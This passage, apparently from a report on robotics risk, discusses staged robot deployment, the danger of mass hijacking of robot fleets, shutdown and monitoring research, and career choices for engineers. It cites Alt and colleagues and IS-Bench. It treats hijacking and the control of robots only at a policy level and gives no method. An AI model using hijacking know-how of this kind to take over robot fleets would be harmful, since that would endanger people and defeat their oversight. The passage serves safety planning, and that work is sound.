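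But learning these lessons doesn't require millions of robots. A thousand robots could complete the three million test tasks described earlier in about four days, and researchers can find security flaws with only a few machines. Some problems, such as a whole city's dependence on robots, appear only when robots are widespread, but the danger of mass hijacking also grows with their number. Governments could therefore get much of the benefit of early experience by allowing thousands of robots under close inspection and requiring makers to prove their robots are secure before selling millions. No major government has adopted such a policy, and competition between the United States and China makes doing so harder.

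### Deciding whether to work in robotics

One engineer's decision changes much less than a government's. If an engineer turns down a job and the company hires someone 90% as productive, the company loses only a tenth of one person's work. The effect also depends on what the engineer would do otherwise. Someone who would otherwise improve frontier models at a leading AI company would probably speed up general AI less by designing robot hands. A mechanical engineer who would otherwise build lifts would not slow general AI by taking the same robotics job.

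The kind of work matters more than the industry. Someone who builds reliable shutdown systems, looks for security flaws or tests how quickly a company can recover a hijacked fleet is working directly on the dangers described in this report. Alt and colleagues argue that robots need dedicated safety research because current methods of training, testing and monitoring AI deal mainly with language. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are recruiting collaborators for their own laboratory, but the tests of Claude in writing and in a simulated robot showed that the gap is real.

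Safety research can also make robots more capable. Alt and colleagues accept that methods for evaluating, monitoring and aligning robots could speed up the robots' development. Even research that adds no new abilities can help companies sell more robots, because customers want machines that don't hurt them.

Alt and colleagues reply that researchers can speed up safety more than capabilities by carefully choosing which projects to pursue and which results to publish. For example, they could report a security flaw privately to the manufacturer, publish a test for dangerous behaviour, and withhold a training method that mainly makes robots more skilful. This is plausible for work on security and shutdown systems, which does little to make robots more dexterous. It is less plausible for reliability research, which often makes robots both safer and more capable.

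Some safety measures make robots less capable. Alt and colleagues cite a test called IS-Bench, in which making models reason about safety reduced dangerous behaviour but made them substantially worse at their tasks. Companies have little commercial reason to develop or adopt measures like that, so an outside researcher who works on them is less likely to duplicate what a robot maker would have done anyway.

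Alt and colleagues also say they would change their minds if models could learn to understand and act in the physical world from text alone, because robots would then have less need for their own model-level safety methods. Astra's skill with robots is some evidence for this, but Astra also learned from images and perhaps from robot data. Even if text were enough, people would still need to work out how to monitor robots and stop them in time, so learning to do that seems a safer career choice than specializing in methods tied to today's robot models.
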